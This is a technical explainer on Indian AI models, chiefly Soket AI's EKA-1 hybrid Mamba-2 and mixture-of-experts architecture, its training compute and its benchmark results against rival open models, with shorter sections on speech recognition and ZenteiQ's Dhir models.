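Noise is the other common weakness. Ordinary phone lines cut off the high frequencies that help distinguish "s" from "f", and callers are often near traffic. Adalat AI's *Vividh-ASR* found that recognisers for Hindi and Malayalam do worse on noisy or spontaneous speech than on clean, read speech, a problem called "studio bias". Adalat AI, which builds transcription for Indian courts, retrained a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, with 244 million parameters, and the result beat public models up to six times as large. Most of the gain came from a higher learning rate, which lets training change the model more at each step. Starting with the difficult recordings helped further in Malayalam. The usual practice of starting with the easy ones often made the results worse.

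The amount and variety of training speech also matter. Gnani.ai says it trained its June model on 14 million hours of audio in 12 languages, including dialects, background noise and mixed languages. The accounts of Chariot's launch give no comparable figure. A bank or government helpline could judge Chariot's recogniser most quickly by running it on a few hundred of its own recorded calls, with the callers' consent, and counting the errors.

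## How is EKA-1 built and trained?

Soket AI designed EKA-1 for work that produces a lot of text. A model solving a maths problem step by step, or repairing a program by running it and reading the errors, can easily write tens of thousands of tokens. In an ordinary transformer, each new token takes a little longer than the last because every layer looks back over all the earlier text, whereas only 6 of EKA-1's 52 layers do this.

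### The path of a token

EKA-1 first looks up a list of numbers for each token. Each of the 52 layers in turn computes an update from the list and adds that update to the list. The output layer then scores every token in the vocabulary.

An ordinary transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token by itself. EKA-1's layers have one part each, so 52 of them are about as deep as 26 ordinary ones. Soket AI interleaves three kinds:

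| Kind of layer | Number | What it does | What it stores about earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 23 | Carries a summary of the text forward | A fixed amount, however long the text |
| Latent attention | 6 | Looks up individual earlier tokens | 320 numbers per token |
| Latent mixture of experts | 23 | Processes each token by itself | Nothing |

### Mamba-2

A Mamba-2 layer keeps a table of numbers, the state, and updates it once per token:

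new state = a × old state + b × x

output = c × new state

Here x is the content of the current token, b determines where in the state the layer writes it, and c determines what the layer reads out. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the layer keeps at each token. The layer computes new values of a, b and c from each token, so it can learn to keep its state through filler words and clear it when the subject changes. After 100 tokens, about 37 percent of the old state is left if a stays at 0.99, and practically none if it stays at 0.9.

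The update takes the same time for the 60,000th token as for the 60th. Training is fast too, because Mamba-2 can process a whole block of tokens with the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do best.

The state's main weakness is its limited room. If an account number appears on page 2 and the model needs it on page 80, the state may have lost some of the digits. Attention keeps a record of every token, so the model can look up the number. *Hybrid* models combine the two. *Multilingual State Space Models for Structured Question Answering in Indic Languages* (2025) describes one such model, Hymba, as using attention for precise recall and the state for summarising.

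There is good evidence that such mixtures work. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared an 8-billion-parameter hybrid with a matching transformer, both trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and the hybrid did better on all 12 standard language tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the hybrid was behind at first, caught up after 1.5 trillion tokens and then pulled ahead. Soket AI trained EKA-1 well past that point. The study didn't test latent attention or latent experts, though, so it supports only part of EKA-1's design.

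### Latent attention

In ordinary attention, each token leaves behind a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. The current token produces a query, q, and the layer compares it with the key kᵢ of every earlier token i:

weight of token i = exp(q · kᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(q · kⱼ) over all tokens j

(The formula leaves out a constant that keeps the scores small.) The layer then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. If the query amounts to "which account number?", the tokens of the account number should get most of the weight.

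A layer does this many times in parallel, in separate "heads". If every head stored its own keys and values, the cache that holds them would become very large. Grouped-query attention is a common remedy, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. With eight sets, and 128 numbers in each key and each value, a layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token.

Latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short record r per token and derives all the keys and values from it. The key is K × r, where K is a matrix that the model learns. The layer doesn't even have to rebuild the keys, because

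q · (K r) = (Kᵀ q) · r

The model can convert the query once and compare it directly with the stored records. Each of EKA-1's records has 320 numbers. DeepSeek's have 576, with 512 for content and 64 for position, so EKA-1's probably have 256 for content and 64 for position.

Other developers chose different attention designs. Sarvam-30B uses grouped-query attention and the larger Sarvam-105B uses latent attention, according to a summary on daily.dev. Trinity Mini, from the American company Arcee, is almost exactly as large as EKA-1, with 26 billion parameters and 3 billion active. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes its layers as alternating between attention over all the text and "local" attention, which covers only nearby tokens.

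### Latent experts

EKA-1's remaining 23 layers hold nearly all of its parameters. Each has 128 experts and sends every token through six of them. The published totals are enough to work out how big the experts are. If the experts have E billion parameters altogether and the rest of the model has R billion, then

E + R = 26.3

(6 ÷ 128) × E + R = 3.6

The solution is E = 23.8 and R = 2.5, so the experts hold about 90 percent of the model's parameters but supply only 1.1 billion of the 3.6 billion active ones. The model has 2,944 experts (128 in each of 23 layers), with about 8 million parameters each. Having many small experts is attractive because each layer can combine its experts in 5.4 billion different ways.

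The experts are "latent" because they work on a shortened version of the token. The layer compresses the token's list of numbers to half its length, runs the six experts on the short list, adds up their results and expands the sum back to full length. This halves the number of parameters in each expert's matrices and the amount of data that GPUs holding different experts have to send each other.

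The drawback is that all 128 experts receive the same compressed input, so none of them can use information that the compression discarded. The compression is a matrix multiplication, so a developer can merge it into each expert's own matrices to get ordinary full-width experts that compute the same thing. Nvidia did this when it moved part of one model into another that had no latent experts, according to its *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). A latent expert is therefore a full-width expert with restrictions, and the design is worthwhile if the savings help the model more than the restrictions hurt it.

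Training also has to spread tokens evenly among the experts, since an expert that gets few tokens learns little. Many developers add a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but the penalty competes with the goal of predicting text. Soket AI balances the experts without such a penalty. In the usual version of this method, the software slightly raises the selection scores of experts that get too few tokens and lowers the scores of those that get too many.

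### The memory for 64,000 tokens

EKA-1 can handle up to 65,536 tokens at once, usually written 64K. At two bytes per number, the six attention layers store

6 × 320 × 2 × 65,536 = 251,658,240 bytes

or 0.234 GiB (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes). Soket AI reports about 0.26 GiB in total, which leaves roughly 0.026 GiB for the Mamba-2 states, or a little over one mebibyte for each of the 23 layers.

An ordinary transformer of similar size would need a store of 7.25 GiB, about 28 times the size of EKA-1's, if it had attention in all 29 of the layers where EKA-1 has either Mamba-2 or attention and stored 2,048 numbers per token in each. Each of those layers would take up 0.25 GiB, almost as much as EKA-1's entire store.

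| Design | Attention layers | Numbers per token in each | Memory at 4,096 tokens | Memory at 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 29 | 2,048 | 0.45 GiB | 7.25 GiB |
| Mamba-2 in 23 of the layers | 6 | 2,048 | 0.12 GiB | 1.52 GiB |
| Latent attention as well (EKA-1) | 6 | 320 | 0.04 GiB | 0.26 GiB |

The two ideas contribute about equally. Replacing most of the attention layers reduces the memory almost fivefold, and compressing the records reduces it almost sixfold again. EKA-1 has no advantage in a very short conversation, because its states take up the same amount of memory however few tokens there are. It uses as much memory as the ordinary transformer at about 200 tokens, and less above that.

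The saving matters most when a server handles many users at once. At two bytes each, EKA-1's parameters take up 53 of the 80 gigabytes on an H100. The remaining space would hold about 100 full-length conversations, before allowing for working memory, compared with three for the ordinary transformer. The smaller store also speeds up generation, because the chip has to read the whole store for every new token. Soket AI found that the time per token rose only 23 percent as answers grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

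### How original is the design?

Soket AI writes that other researchers had already studied each of EKA-1's components, and that its own contribution was to combine and tune them. The combination has a close precedent in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025. Like EKA-1, Nano has 52 layers, divided into 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 expert layers and 6 attention layers, and sends each token to 6 of 128 experts. EKA-1 also has latent experts and multi-token prediction, which the larger Nemotron 3 models add to Nano's design, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Efficient and Open Intelligence*.

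Soket AI's main changes to the architecture are latent attention and a new tokenizer. Latent attention makes EKA-1's cache 37 percent smaller than that of Nemotron 3 Nano, which stores 512 numbers per token in each attention layer.

Business Standard reports that Soket AI trained EKA-1 from scratch, although the model shares its layout with Nvidia's. Soket used far more computing time than it would have needed to adapt Nvidia's model, and the differences in the experts, attention and vocabulary would have prevented it from copying most of the parameters. Both companies have published their weights, so anyone can compare them.

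Copying a proven architecture was sensible for a team of 20. A failed experiment with a new one could have wasted months of computing time, and Soket AI had more to contribute on Indian languages than on architecture.

### Thirteen trillion tokens, half of them used

Soket AI collected 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific text, books and synthetic text (written by other models). The corpus covers 39 natural languages, including 16 that are neither English nor scheduled languages of India. CFi.CN reports that Soket AI prioritized several languages of the global South alongside the Indian ones.

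The filters that remove bad text have a separate threshold for each language. A threshold that works for English might discard most of the available Santali text, because there is little polished Santali writing online.

Pre-training used 6.5 trillion of the 13 trillion tokens. Developers usually repeat the best or scarcest text several times and skip much of the ordinary web, so Soket AI probably left some of its corpus out of training entirely. Sarvam AI pre-trained its 30-billion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026). That is about two and a half times as many as EKA-1 had. The comparison is fair for Indian text because the two tokenizers are about equally efficient on it.

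The 7.5 trillion tokens in the November announcement probably include mid-training, the two later stages that train the model on longer texts. The extra trillion would be a lot for that purpose alone, since Nvidia used 35 billion to extend one of its models to a million tokens of context. But Soket AI also used these stages to train the model on more reasoning data and whole collections of code files, which could account for most of the trillion.

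Because Indian-language text is scarce, Nvidia generated its own. For 12 of the 22 languages Nvidia covered, Google's Gemma 4 translated English documents and scored each translation from 0 to 100. Nvidia kept translations that scored at least 75 and had Gemma 4 rewrite and recheck the rest. The full collection contains 2.83 trillion tokens. Nvidia then trained its 120-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens. Only 10 billion of these were Indian-language text, some of it from this collection. The model's score on MILU, the test of knowledge in Indian languages, rose from 72.5 to 77.9 percent.

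This looks like a cheap way to improve EKA-1, especially as Nvidia is making the collection public. But a model that grades its own translations may score them too highly, as Nvidia acknowledges, and translating American web pages adds no information about India.

Soket AI's chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, told IANS that EKA-1 was "specifically tailored to India's unique banking, financial services and cybersecurity landscape". The sources in the corpus are general, so any tailoring to banks probably happened during fine-tuning.

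### Two optimisers

An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text. The usual choice, AdamW, treats every parameter separately. It keeps a running average of the direction each one should move and divides that average by the typical size of past adjustments, so that it still trains parameters with small or rare signals.

Soket AI used AdamW for some of the parameters and a newer optimiser, Muon, for the matrices, which make up most of the model. Muon looks at the proposed adjustment to a whole matrix. A few strong patterns usually dominate such an adjustment and drown out the rest. Muon keeps the patterns but makes them all the same strength:

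adjustment = U × S × Vᵀ becomes U × Vᵀ

U and V contain the patterns, and S contains their strengths. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW to reach the same loss. Muon also needs less memory, because it keeps one running average per parameter instead of AdamW's two.

Muon can make attention unstable. The scores q · k sometimes grow until one token gets nearly all the weight, and training may then break down. To prevent this, Soket AI rescaled queries and keys to a standard size and used QK-Clip, which shrinks the matrices that produce them whenever a score passes a limit.

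EKA-1 also learned to predict more than one token ahead. This gives it more to learn from each passage, and the extra predictions can serve as drafts that speed up text generation, as they do in Nvidia's models.

### From 4,000 tokens to 64,000

Soket AI pre-trained EKA-1 on passages of about 4,000 tokens, which limits the computation attention needs, and lengthened them to 64,000 during mid-training. Lengthening passages is tricky for an ordinary transformer. Attention by itself ignores word order, so most models mark positions by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys, with a larger rotation for each later token. If a model has been trained on only 4,096 positions, token 50,000 produces rotations that were absent from its training.

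The remedy is to slow the rotations. For a sixteenfold extension, they could be slowed sixteenfold, so that token 65,536 gets the rotation that token 4,096 had before. But slowing all the pairs equally would make neighbouring words hard to tell apart. YaRN, the method Soket AI used in fine-tuning, therefore leaves the fast-rotating pairs unchanged and slows mainly the others.

Only EKA-1's six attention layers need this change, because the Mamba-2 layers read tokens in order and have no position markers to adjust. Soket AI reports that the loss stayed smooth as the texts grew longer. A smooth loss shows that training remained stable, but a model can predict long texts well on average and still fail to find a particular fact in them.

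### Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning

Soket AI then fine-tuned the model on example answers, in stages of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. The published weights are the result of this fine-tuning. Most of the models that Soket AI compared with EKA-1 have also had reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning works especially well in mathematics and programming, the fields in which EKA-1 is meant to excel, because software can check the answers.

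Soket AI is still working on this stage and will publish results on agentic tasks once it is finished. This is awkward because the company already promotes the model for such tasks. A model can learn what a good solution looks like from example answers, but practising with tools also requires it to recover from its own mistakes.

Sarvam AI promoted Sarvam-105B, another of the Mission's models, for agentic tasks and tool use in February, ETV Bharat reported, so Business Standard was wrong to call EKA-1 the first model of its kind that can complete tasks rather than just answer questions. Soket AI has released LOOP, open-source software that lets a model plan, use tools and continue over many steps, so developers can already try EKA-1 on such work.

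### How much computing did it take?

By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter for each token (two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments), EKA-1's pre-training took

6 × 3.6 billion × 6.5 trillion = 1.4 × 10²³ operations

Soket AI reports that the final run took about 794,000 GPU-hours on 896 H100s. That is 37 days of continuous use, and it would cost about $1.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the chips could have done 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. By this estimate, Soket AI used only 5 percent of their capacity.

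The rule of thumb leaves out some real work:

| Work that the rule omits | Rough addition |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, if it took a trillion tokens | 15 percent |
| Computing intermediate results twice to save memory, a common practice | Up to 33 percent |
| Predicting further tokens, if EKA-1 is as wide as Nemotron 3 Nano | 20 to 25 percent |
| Comparing tokens in attention and updating the Mamba-2 states | A few percent |

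Even if all of these apply, they only double the total, and the chips would still have run at about a tenth of their capacity. By the same rule, DeepSeek's chips ran at about 35 percent of capacity when it pre-trained its much larger V3 model in 2024, partly because it used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

Small dense models have a simple design and can be trained quickly. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes training a 3.8-billion-parameter model on 65.3 billion tokens in 43 hours, using eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That is 190 million tokens per GPU-hour, against 8 million for EKA-1, which has slightly fewer active parameters. A B200 is a bit more than twice as fast as an H100, so a tenfold difference remains after adjusting for the faster chips.

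Much of it probably comes from the experts. A chip has to read an expert's parameters from memory to use it, and an H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. An expert therefore needs roughly 300 tokens at a time to keep the chip busy. If a GPU is working on 8,192 tokens, the average expert gets 384, and the less-used ones get too few. GPUs can pool their tokens, but sending tokens between GPUs takes time. Vergnes's eight chips were in one machine and hardly had to do this. Soket AI's total may also include time lost to crashes and restarts.

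Soket AI says it aims for the most quality "per training FLOP and per inference byte", where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. EKA-1 needs few operations and little memory, but its many small parts make it hard to keep a chip fully occupied, so it can still waste GPU-hours. This may be a reasonable trade-off, because Soket AI trains the model once and hopes that customers will run it for years.

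The number of operations doesn't determine how good a model is either. The American company Magic, which also uses the six-operations rule, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting unseen text with about half of GPT-3's computation, for about $0.5 million. That is roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations, hardly more than EKA-1 took. Soket AI could therefore improve a lot without more chips by using its operations and GPU-hours better.

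Soket AI will need to use more of its GPUs' capacity to train the 120-billion-parameter model it plans for early 2027. If that model has 12 billion active parameters, like Nvidia's model of the same size, and trains on 6.5 trillion tokens, the run would occupy all 1,536 of Soket AI's H100s for 71 days at 5 percent of capacity. At 20 percent, it would take 18 days, leaving time for a second attempt if the first failed.

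## How good are EKA-1 and Chariot-1 as language models?

Soket AI compared EKA-1 with seven open-weight models of similar size: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, Sarvam-30B, Meta's Muse Glimmer, Google's Gemma 4 (the 26-billion-parameter version), GLM-4.7-Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. EKA-1 came first on one set of programming problems and in the lower half on most of the other tests. The launch accounts of Chariot-1 give no test scores for its language model.

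| Test | What the model has to do | EKA-1 (percent) | Best rival (percent) | EKA-1's rank of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Answer multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects | 80.5 | 91.9 (Qwen3.8) | 5 |
| MILU | Answer multiple-choice questions from Indian exams, mostly in Indian languages | 49.9 | 72.6 (Muse Glimmer) | 4 |
| XQuAD-IN | Find the answer to a question in a passage, in Indian languages | 86.0 | 90.2 (Muse Glimmer) | 4 |
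| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 82.7 | 88.3 (Muse Glimmer) | 6 |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that software can check, such as a minimum length | 72.6 | 94.5 (Gemma 4) | 8 |
| HumanEval | Complete a short Python function | 95.1 | 90.9 (GPT-OSS) | 1 |
| HumanEval+ | The same, with many more checks of each function | 89.6 | 86.0 (GPT-OSS) | 1 |
| MBPP | Write a short Python function from a one-sentence description | 89.9 | 95.5 (Gemma 4) | 6 |
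| MBPP+ | The same, with more checks | 75.1 | 82.8 (Gemma 4) | 8 |
| GSM8K | Solve school word problems | 92.0 | 95.1 (Muse Glimmer) | 7 |
| MATH-500 | Solve competition maths problems | 92.2 | 98.2 (Gemma 4) | 7 |

The two Indian-language results are further apart than the identical ranks suggest. MILU's questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing gets about 25 percent. If EKA-1 guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew the answer to about a third of the questions ((49.9 − 25) ÷ 75), while Muse Glimmer knew nearly two-thirds. On XQuAD-IN, where the answer is in the passage, EKA-1 is only about four points behind the leader. It therefore looks much better suited to answering questions about documents in Hindi or Tamil than to answering from memory. (Another language model graded XQuAD-IN, so a correct answer in slightly different words could still count.)

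EKA-1 got 39 of the 500 competition maths problems wrong and Gemma 4 got nine wrong, a gap of only six percentage points but more than four times as many errors. On IFEval, a model fails a prompt if it misses any of the instructions in it, and EKA-1 failed more than one prompt in four. That failure rate matters to a bank that needs every answer in a fixed format.

### What reinforcement learning might change

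EKA-1 was not trained with reinforcement learning, unlike most of the rivals, and this probably explains much of its deficit in maths and in following instructions. Gnani.ai's Evon v3.3 provides some evidence for this. It started from Nemotron 3 Nano, so it has nearly the same layout as EKA-1. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved Evon's maths, science and instruction following.

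It also made Evon more likely to reply in English when it had to find answers in Indian-language passages. The share of English answers rose from 8.7 to 91.7 percent, because the rewards did not require the requested language. Evon's score on the task fell, although it could probably still read the passages. Its accuracy roughly doubled on the questions it answered in the right script, but those may have been the easier ones. In a separate experiment, Raj and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a reward for answering in the right language.

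Soket AI has good reason to include a similar reward in EKA-1's reinforcement learning. Without one, EKA-1 could gain several points in maths but lose its good result on XQuAD-IN.

### Is EKA-1 really the best at coding?

EKA-1 solved 156 of HumanEval's 164 problems, seven more than GPT-OSS-20B. But some of the other models' scores are implausible. Gemma 4 got 34.8 percent on HumanEval and 95.5 percent on MBPP, although both tests consist of short Python exercises.

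Sarvam AI had tested four of the same models earlier in 2026 for its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. Each cell in the table below gives Soket AI's score first and Sarvam AI's second.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | MATH-500 | MILU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 74.4 / 97.6 | 90.5 / 91.9 | 97.6 / 98.0 | 45.0 / 64.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 41.5 / 96.3 | 88.9 / 91.8 | 90.6 / 97.0 | 48.5 / 75.6 |
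| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.9 / 95.7 | 91.5 / 95.3 | 95.2 / 94.2 | 49.3 / 73.7 |
| Sarvam-30B | 84.8 / 92.1 | 92.6 / 92.7 | 97.0 / 97.0 | 48.3 / 76.8 |

The scores the two companies report differ by at most four points on MBPP but by up to 55 on HumanEval. Only the Sarvam-30B figures come from the model's own maker, but Sarvam AI had no reason to inflate the scores of the other three models, all of which beat Sarvam-30B on HumanEval.

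The most likely cause is the way Soket AI's software handled the answers. HumanEval gives the model the start of a function to continue. Chat models often rewrite the whole function and add an explanation around it, so the testing software has to extract the code. If the software pastes the complete function below the unfinished one, a correct solution may fail. A model that reasons at length can also run out of tokens before it writes the code.

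HumanEval+ supports this explanation, because it shows that Gemma 4's code was good when the software counted it. The benchmark uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval with about 80 times as many checks, which catch functions that only work in simple cases. Of the 57 HumanEval problems Gemma 4 passed, it also passed the stricter checks on 55 (96 percent), compared with 147 of 156 (94 percent) for EKA-1. Gemma 4's MBPP score rules out the possibility that it is a weak programmer that solved only the easiest problems.

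If Sarvam AI's scores replaced Soket AI's, EKA-1 would rank fourth of the five models, four problems behind Nemotron 3 Nano. On MBPP+, where the rivals' scores look normal, EKA-1 ranks last, but only one problem behind the next model. It probably writes short Python functions about as well as other good models of its size.

Writing short Python functions is also a poor test of coding in 2026. HumanEval dates from 2021, and its problems have been online ever since, so any large collection of web text may include the answers. In Sarvam AI's results, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral scored 92.9 percent on HumanEval and Sarvam-30B scored 92.1. On LiveCodeBench, which uses recent problems from programming contests, the Mistral model scored 26 percent and Sarvam-30B scored 70, so a model with a HumanEval score of 95 could be strong or weak on recent contest problems.

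### How secure is fourth place on MILU?

EKA-1's rank on MILU is uncertain. The four rivals in the table scored 20 to 29 points higher in Sarvam AI's tests than in Soket AI's, according to Hugging Face's *sarvam-30b*, a copy of Sarvam AI's description of the model. Both companies reported almost the same maths scores for three of the four, so Soket AI evidently had the right models and they were working. The difference must come from how each company ran MILU.

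Sarvam AI allowed up to 65,536 tokens for the question and answer together, which leaves plenty of room for reasoning. If Soket AI allowed much less, or asked for an immediate answer, every model that relies on long reasoning would have scored lower. EKA-1's score of 49.9 percent may then be too low as well.

The four rivals also rank differently in the two companies' tests, with Sarvam-30B third among them in Soket AI's and first in Sarvam AI's. EKA-1 beat three of the four by less than two points, so different settings could easily move it down to seventh. Different settings are much less likely to explain Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4's lead of around 20 points.

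For the same reason, it isn't clear whether EKA-1 is better than Sarvam-30B, the Mission's earlier model of about the same size. EKA-1 is ahead on five of Soket AI's 11 tests and behind on six. One of its biggest leads is on XQuAD-IN, 86.0 to 62.6, but Sarvam-30B has been through reinforcement learning and might also tend to answer in the wrong language, as Evon does.

### Serving speed

Soket AI calls efficiency "the clearest result so far", and the evidence here is better. The company sent each model 100 simultaneous requests with 1,000-token prompts and had it write replies of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. It ran the tests in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. In these tests, EKA-1's time per token rose by only 23 percent.

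At 64,000 tokens, EKA-1 produced more tokens per second than any other model in the test. Its throughput was 3.2 times that of Sarvam-30B in vLLM and 3.0 times in SGLang. Soket AI ran every model at 16-bit precision except GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI distributes in a compressed form of about four bits per parameter. EKA-1 was faster than GPT-OSS-20B even though compression normally speeds up a model and so probably helped GPT-OSS-20B.

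Soket AI tested the speed of an intermediate version of EKA-1, but later training shouldn't affect the speed much. The choice of software matters more. EKA-1 was 1.2 times as fast as Nemotron 3 Nano in vLLM and 2.3 times as fast in SGLang. The speeds of two models with such similar designs shouldn't differ by a factor of two, so SGLang probably runs Nemotron inefficiently.

Sarvam-30B may have been tested at a similar disadvantage. Sarvam AI rewrote much of the software that runs the model, and reports that this gives it three to six times the throughput of a Qwen3 model on H100 chips. Soket AI tested Sarvam-30B in the standard programs, so Soket AI's threefold lead could shrink considerably against Sarvam AI's own system. The comparison is also getting old, since Sarvam AI's documentation, *Sarvam-30B (Deprecated)*, marks the model as being phased out.

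The test conditions suit EKA-1 very well. With 100 conversations of 64,000 tokens each, it needs about 26 GiB of memory to store the earlier text. Sarvam-30B would need roughly 120 to 240 GiB, judging by its 19 layers, each with four sets of keys and values. Most of this advantage would remain for a coding agent that works for an hour, but it would be much smaller for a customer-service bot that writes 400 tokens at a time.

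On Indian text, EKA-1's speed lead over Nemotron is larger in words per second than in tokens per second. Nemotron's tokenizer averages 3.5 tokens per word across eight Indian languages, according to Raj and colleagues, and EKA-1's probably averages about two. EKA-1's lead in vLLM is 1.2 times in tokens per second, but would be closer to twofold in words per second.

Speed on long texts is useful only if the model can still find details in them. Before fine-tuning, Evon's score for retrieving exact details fell from 95.9 with 8,000 tokens of text to 14.0 with 128,000. Later training raised its average recall from 57.1 to 84.0, so the layout doesn't make the task impossible. EKA-1 may do better because its length limit is half of Evon's and it uses a different kind of attention. Before relying on the model, a buyer should still test it by hiding a few account numbers in a long document and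 asking it to find them.

### What is known about Chariot-1's text quality

The only evidence of how well Chariot-1 writes is the ministry's claim of a 5 to 8 percent gain from IndicShift. That claim compares a model that uses IndicShift with one that doesn't, so it can't show how good either of them is. If the model without IndicShift scored 40 percent on MILU, a gain of 5 to 8 percentage points would bring Chariot-1 to between 45 and 48 percent, below EKA-1. If it scored 70 percent, the same gain would put Chariot-1 ahead of every model that Soket AI tested.

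A gain of 5 percent is also small compared with the effect of test settings, which moved Sarvam-30B's MILU score by more than 28 points. To show the gain convincingly, Chariot would have to test both versions with identical prompts and limits, and preferably train each more than once, because two training runs can differ slightly by chance. Chariot may have measured the gain on any of its three model sizes, and a gain at 745 million parameters may not carry over to 10.7 billion.

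By an informal rule, a mixture-of-experts model performs about as well as a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of its total and active parameter counts. For the largest Chariot-1 that is √(10.7 × 4), or about 6.5 billion parameters, and for EKA-1 it is about 9.7 billion. With equally good data and training, Chariot-1 should be somewhat weaker than EKA-1. With better Indian-language data, it could still beat EKA-1 on MILU, where EKA-1 is not strong.

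Chariot could easily settle the question by running all of MILU, because the test covers English and the same ten Indian languages as Chariot-1.

### Independent tests and the leading models

No independent test of either model seems to have appeared by 5 December, which is unsurprising for EKA-1 because its weights had been public for only a few days. Sarvam-30B's results give some reason to trust a developer's figures on harder tests. Sarvam AI reported 66.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis later measured 63 percent, according to Opper's *Sarvam 30B*.

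The tests in Soket AI's comparison are a poor measure of how far a model is from the best ones, because small models already score over 90 percent on many of them. Harder tests separate models better. Sarvam-30B scores 97 percent on MATH-500 but only 8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. It scores 2 percent on Terminal-Bench Hard, which consists of difficult tasks at a computer's command line. EKA-1 is roughly level with Sarvam-30B on the easier tests and hasn't yet been trained to use tools, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

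Muse Glimmer also allows an indirect comparison with the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave it 35 points in August on an index that combines several tests. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.2 had 57, and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that Meta had released 16 months earlier, had 14. EKA-1 trails Muse Glimmer on eight of Soket AI's 11 tests, and two of its three wins are the doubtful HumanEval scores. EKA-1 would therefore probably get fewer than 35 points, more than 20 behind Muse Spark. The best models of December are stronger than Muse Spark was in August, so EKA-1's gap to them is wider. Chariot-1 is probably even further behind, unless its training was exceptionally good.

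EKA-1 has 3.6 billion active parameters, so it can't reasonably be expected to match the world's largest systems. But even among eight small open models, it came seventh in maths, one of its chosen fields. That is a long way from Vaishnaw's goal of the world's top five.

Soket AI's planned 120-billion-parameter model will face tougher competition. Nvidia has already released Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open-weight model of the same size. It solves 51.8 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, which involve changing real software projects, and 62.7 percent of those on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Nvidia raised the Terminal-Bench score to 71.9 percent by running several attempts in parallel and having the model check them.

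## What are ZenteiQ's Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B for?

Dhir 2B and 5B are mainly for answering questions about documents on a phone or office computer without an internet connection. According to ANI's report on webindia123, Krishnan also listed mathematics, coding, scientific research and cybersecurity as uses for the models launched on 3 November, EKA-1 and Dhir, but mathematics and coding are EKA-1's specialities.

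ZenteiQ's scientific model seems to be a separate project from Dhir. When the Mission chose the company in September 2025, the plan was for an 8-billion-parameter engineering model, according to a press quotation in Zenteiq's *The Intelligent Surrogate for Engineering Design*. Three days after the Dhir launch, *ZenteiQ boosts inference throughput with Google Gateway* (Sugue, 2026) described the company's work on models of 9 and 35 billion parameters that are meant to work with physical laws and numerical solvers. The 9-billion-parameter model is probably the one ZenteiQ promised in 2025, and Dhir is probably a general-purpose model that it could finish sooner.

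### What ZenteiQ has disclosed

Both Dhir models are mixture-of-experts models that ZenteiQ trained from scratch. The launch coverage gives their total sizes but not their active parameter counts, which largely determine how fast they run.

The size of the Dhir 2B file, 1.21 gigabytes, suggests that "2B" is the model's total number of parameters and that fewer are active for each token. Four-bit formats usually also store a scaling factor for each small group of parameters, which raises the average to between 4.5 and 5 bits per parameter. At that rate, the file holds about 2 billion parameters. A Dhir 5B file in the same format would be about 3 gigabytes.

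A good phone can read about 75 gigabytes a second from memory. At that speed, a dense model the size of Dhir 2B could generate at most 62 tokens a second, and one the size of Dhir 5B at most 25. These limits triple if only a third of the parameters are active, so the mixture of experts matters most for Dhir 5B, which might otherwise feel slow.

ZenteiQ could have saved money by adapting an existing model. DheeYantra and NxtGen Cloud Technologies adapted Alibaba's Qwen3-4B into a 4-billion-parameter assistant for 14 Indian languages, according to Featherless' *dhee-nxtgen-qwen3-indic* (2026). But such a model usually keeps Qwen3's tokenizer, which is inefficient on Hindi. If Dhir's tokenizer is as efficient on Hindi as Sarvam-30B's, Dhir would write Hindi over three times as fast as a Qwen3-based model at the same number of tokens per second. This speed might be the best reason to train a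 phone model from scratch.

The launch accounts also leave out the number of experts, the maximum text length, and the amount and sources of the training data. Anyone who downloads the weights can learn most of the architecture from the files. The training data is harder to reconstruct, so it is the most important thing for ZenteiQ's forthcoming technical report to cover.

### Why use a small model for engineering?

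A small model has limited room for facts. According to Makhana Mornings, ZenteiQ describes Dhir's factual recall as weak when no document is supplied, and recommends reference material and human review for important uses. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, but only 0.7 bits when its parameters are compressed to four bits each. By that estimate, Dhir 2B could store about 500 megabytes of facts, or 175 megabytes after compression.

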